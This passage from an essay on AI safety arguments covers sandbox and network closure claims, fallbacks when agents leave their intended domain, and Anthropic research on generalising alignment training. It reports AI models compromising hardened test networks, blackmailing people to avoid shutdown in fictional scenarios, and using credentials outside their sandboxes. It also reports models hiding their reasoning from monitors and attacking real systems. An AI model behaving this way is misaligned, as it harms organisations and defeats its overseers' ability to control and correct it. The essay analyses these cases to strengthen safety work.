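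Only two of the five changes put the server in a weird state. One creates two entries with the same password, and the other creates an entry whose secret is zero. Every later message either leaves the server in the same kind of weird state or returns it to a valid one, and an attacker without the flip can obtain all the same outputs. To imitate a flip at one exact place in memory, the attacker may have to fill 4,999 other places with dummy entries and then remove them, which takes 9,998 messages. Rounding this up to 10,000, the chance of success for an attacker with one flip is at most

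$$\frac{n+10{,}000}{2^{32}}.$$

For an attacker who sends 1,000 messages, this is about 1 in 390,000.

Dullien's conclusion that the flip cannot even double the attacker's chances is slightly too strong, because his argument supports it only for attacks of at least 10,000 messages. He also leaves two lemmas about the possible memory states unproved, saying that readers can verify them from the 45 lines of code. The bound is still impressive, because it holds even for an attacker of unlimited ability who can only send messages and flip one bit. For this tiny server, the term for excess capability disappears, and all the remaining uncertainty is about faults the proof does not cover, such as a second flip or a flip in a protected cell.

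Dullien calls such statements "supremely difficult" for complex systems. He gives examples of memory faults, including random bit flips caused by failing hardware, that much of the security community believed nobody could exploit until somebody did. For anything as large as a company network, designers have to rely on capable attackers having tried and failed, so the strength of their claim depends on how skilled those attackers were.

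### How fast the capability term moves

AISI's tests show how quickly such a claim can become false. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended simulated network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had undergone threat modelling, in which designers work out how someone might attack, and a security review of its design. It contained no planted route for an attacker. A US security company helped to build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had separate sections for corporate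 systems, management and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. A model started on one machine with no login details for the company's systems and had to obtain the scrambled form of the research section's administrator password.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A designer who had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol could reasonably have concluded that it was closed, but that conclusion would not have held for the next generation of models.

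The new models also made repeated attempts affordable. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At the lower price, $10,000 buys about 60 attempts.

The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's in several ways. No defenders were watching, AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services directly. The result therefore reflects both greater capability and an unlisted fault, and it doesn't show whether the network AISI meant to build would have stopped the models. This illustrates why a claim of closure has to name both terms, since even a specialist team that had its design reviewed built a network that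 differed from that design.

AISI also estimates the trend from the length of the hacking tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Suppose a designer shows that a sandbox would hold against models that can complete tasks eight times as long as current models can. That margin is three doublings, so it would last 24 months at the older rate but about 14 at the newer one.

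Measuring the current level is also difficult. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability, so a test with a small budget may set $C$ too low. And a developer cannot keep $C$ low for long by restricting access to its best models. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted by Help Net Security, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

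Some barriers still held. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Closure relative to current models is therefore possible for well-built targets, but a claim of closure needs a date, a margin and someone to repeat the tests.

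### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles have long had to plan for a vehicle leaving its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the driving system, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The engineering society SAE International defines the term in J3016, its standard on driving automation. It also covers what should happen when the vehicle leaves those conditions or something breaks. At one level of automation, a person has to take over when the system signals. At the next, the vehicle must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for example by stopping at the roadside.

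A safety argument of this kind doesn't require premise 2, that the system can act only in its domain. It depends on noticing an exit and responding well. If a monitor notices a fraction $d$ of exits and the fallback then works in a fraction $f$ of those, the risk of an unprotected exit is

$$P(\text{exit})\times(1-df).$$

With $d=0.9$ and $f=0.95$, about 14.5% of exits remain unprotected. Keeping the system inside its domain still helps, because fewer exits mean proportionally fewer failures, but a single exit no longer invalidates the argument.

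The fallback can itself cause harm if the system misjudges the situation. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull out of traffic, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise described this error in a recall notice the following month. The taxi was on the kind of city street it was meant for, so a monitor that compared the listed conditions with the real ones would have found nothing wrong. The listed conditions did not include whether a person was under the car, but the routine for pulling out of traffic assumed that no one was.

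For an AI agent, the simplest fallback is to pause the run. In June 2026 OpenAI's monitoring detected its agents' scan of the research network, but staff let the run continue, so $d$ was adequate and $f$ was zero. OpenAI's new rules allow up to an hour between a worrying action and a pause. A one-hour delay would be short enough for an intrusion that spreads over 13 hours, but it is 400 times as long as the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its database. An agent's own means of stopping can also fail, as it did for the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that could not quit its task.

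Detection may also become harder as models improve, because many monitors read a model's written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Self-driving cars don't present this problem in the same form, because bad weather doesn't become harder to detect as a car's driving improves.

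### Safe conduct on the inputs a system meets

After a system leaves its domain, and until a fallback succeeds, the outcome depends on what the system does. A designer who expects exits therefore relies partly on how the system behaves outside its domain, and a purely domain-based argument was supposed to make that reliance unnecessary. This doesn't imply that the designer needs worst-case value alignment.

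The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a weaker requirement in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He wrote it shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, in reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith accepts that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would probably produce a worthless world. But he wants AI systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. This requires a system to behave safely on the dangerous inputs (those that give it such an opportunity) that it actually receives.

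In the earlier notation, worst-case alignment requires the harm $L(v^*,O)$ to stay within the acceptable limit $c$ for every set of options $O$. Carlsmith's requirement is

$$L(v^*,O)\le c \quad\text{for every } O \text{ in } M,$$

where $M$ contains only the sets of options that the system will really meet. Developers can work on either side of this. They can improve the values, or they can shrink $M$ by restricting what the system can do, which Carlsmith calls option control. Sandboxes and limited credentials therefore keep their purpose even though they leak.

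Reducing a model's dangerous opportunities and reducing its tendency to misuse them have multiplicative effects. Suppose a model meets a dangerous opportunity in one run in 1,000 and misuses 3% of these opportunities. A million runs then produce about 30 incidents. Making either the opportunities or the misuse ten times rarer reduces this to 3. Doing both reduces it to 0.3, if the model is no more likely to misuse the opportunities that remain. That condition could fail, because the gaps that remain after the others are fixed may be the ones that only a determined agent finds.

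Carlsmith also argues that rejecting bad options tolerates more error than pursuing good outcomes. He likens rejecting an option to classifying photographs of cats, and pursuing good outcomes to searching for the most catlike image possible. An image classifier with a strange concept of a cat can be fooled by specially constructed pictures and still be right about nearly every photograph it receives. Searching for the most catlike image would be much more likely to expose the flaws in that concept. Likewise, a system might care about something that differs slightly from honesty but leads to the same behaviour in training. It would be unsafe only if that difference affected its behaviour in a situation it actually faced.

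The comparison is weakest when an agent is working hard on a difficult task. Nobody selects ordinary photographs to fool the classifier, but an agent's own search can select actions that fall just outside what it has learned to reject. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously and calls it "nearest unblocked neighbor". In Anthropic's replays, for example, Mythos 5 gave up its original route for uploading the package but sometimes looked for a simulated one instead. That alternative may have been harmless, but this kind of search will also find harmful ones.

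The incidents of 2026 also show that meeting the weaker requirement is not easy. In Anthropic's review, only about one run in 23,500 broke into a real organisation's systems. Most of the runs probably never came near a real target, so this rate is weak evidence of how the models behave on dangerous inputs. When Anthropic replayed the moment when its research model had stopped, the model usually carried on. The overall rate was low mainly because few runs had the opportunity to break in.

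$M$ also contains situations that nobody foresaw, since an exit is by definition outside the designer's list. A developer who claims to know everything in $M$ is making another closure assumption, though a less dangerous one, because an omission leads to harm only if the system also behaves badly in the omitted situation. So the requirement depends on whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. Carlsmith is moderately hopeful about this for systems of intermediate ability, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power if their motives are strange.

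### How far alignment training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. In these scenarios, the model used tools to act as an agent inside a company. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and the researchers concluded that this gap was largely responsible. Giving the model tools therefore took it outside the domain its safety training had assumed. Where that training gave no guidance, the model seems to have fallen back on text about AIs in its training data, including science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

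Kutasov and colleagues then tried several fixes on Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it in three situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model resists | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
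| A larger set of these, 85 million tokens | About 1% |

Demonstrating the right action in almost the same situation had surprisingly little effect, but adding the reasons had a large one. The most informative result came from training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, with no tools and no temptation for the model itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens of scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misalignment rate was 19%, so the format of the conversations alone does not explain the improvement.

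This is good evidence that training in one domain can improve conduct in another. In the same work, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

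Other work at Anthropic suggests why results can differ so much. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. Demonstrations of good behaviour are compatible with more than one set of values, and what a model has learned beforehand helps determine which set it applies to new cases. Developers can use this to improve a model, but it also means they can't predict its behaviour in new cases from the demonstrations alone.

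Seven months after the work by Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey gave a less hopeful assessment, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that the effects of some carefully written data carry over to some distant tests, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens, after a summer in which Claude models had attacked real systems. His judgement deserves more weight for exits, because the model in the blackmail scenarios could see that it faced an ethical choice, whereas models in the incidents, under pressure to finish a hard task, persuaded themselves that no real person was involved. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments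 that encourage it, and that pressure leads many systems to the gaps.

Newer models can behave better outside the assumed domain than their predecessors, but they don't always. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. However, in September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

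OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment, so developers have to rely on tests in more limited settings. Developers then trust a model's conduct, as they trust a sandbox, because it held up in the situations somebody tried. An argument that uses both is stronger than either alone only to the extent that the two fail in different situations. Long, difficult tasks weaken the combined argument, because they give an agent more time to find a gap in the sandbox and also seem to be where its alignment training works least well.
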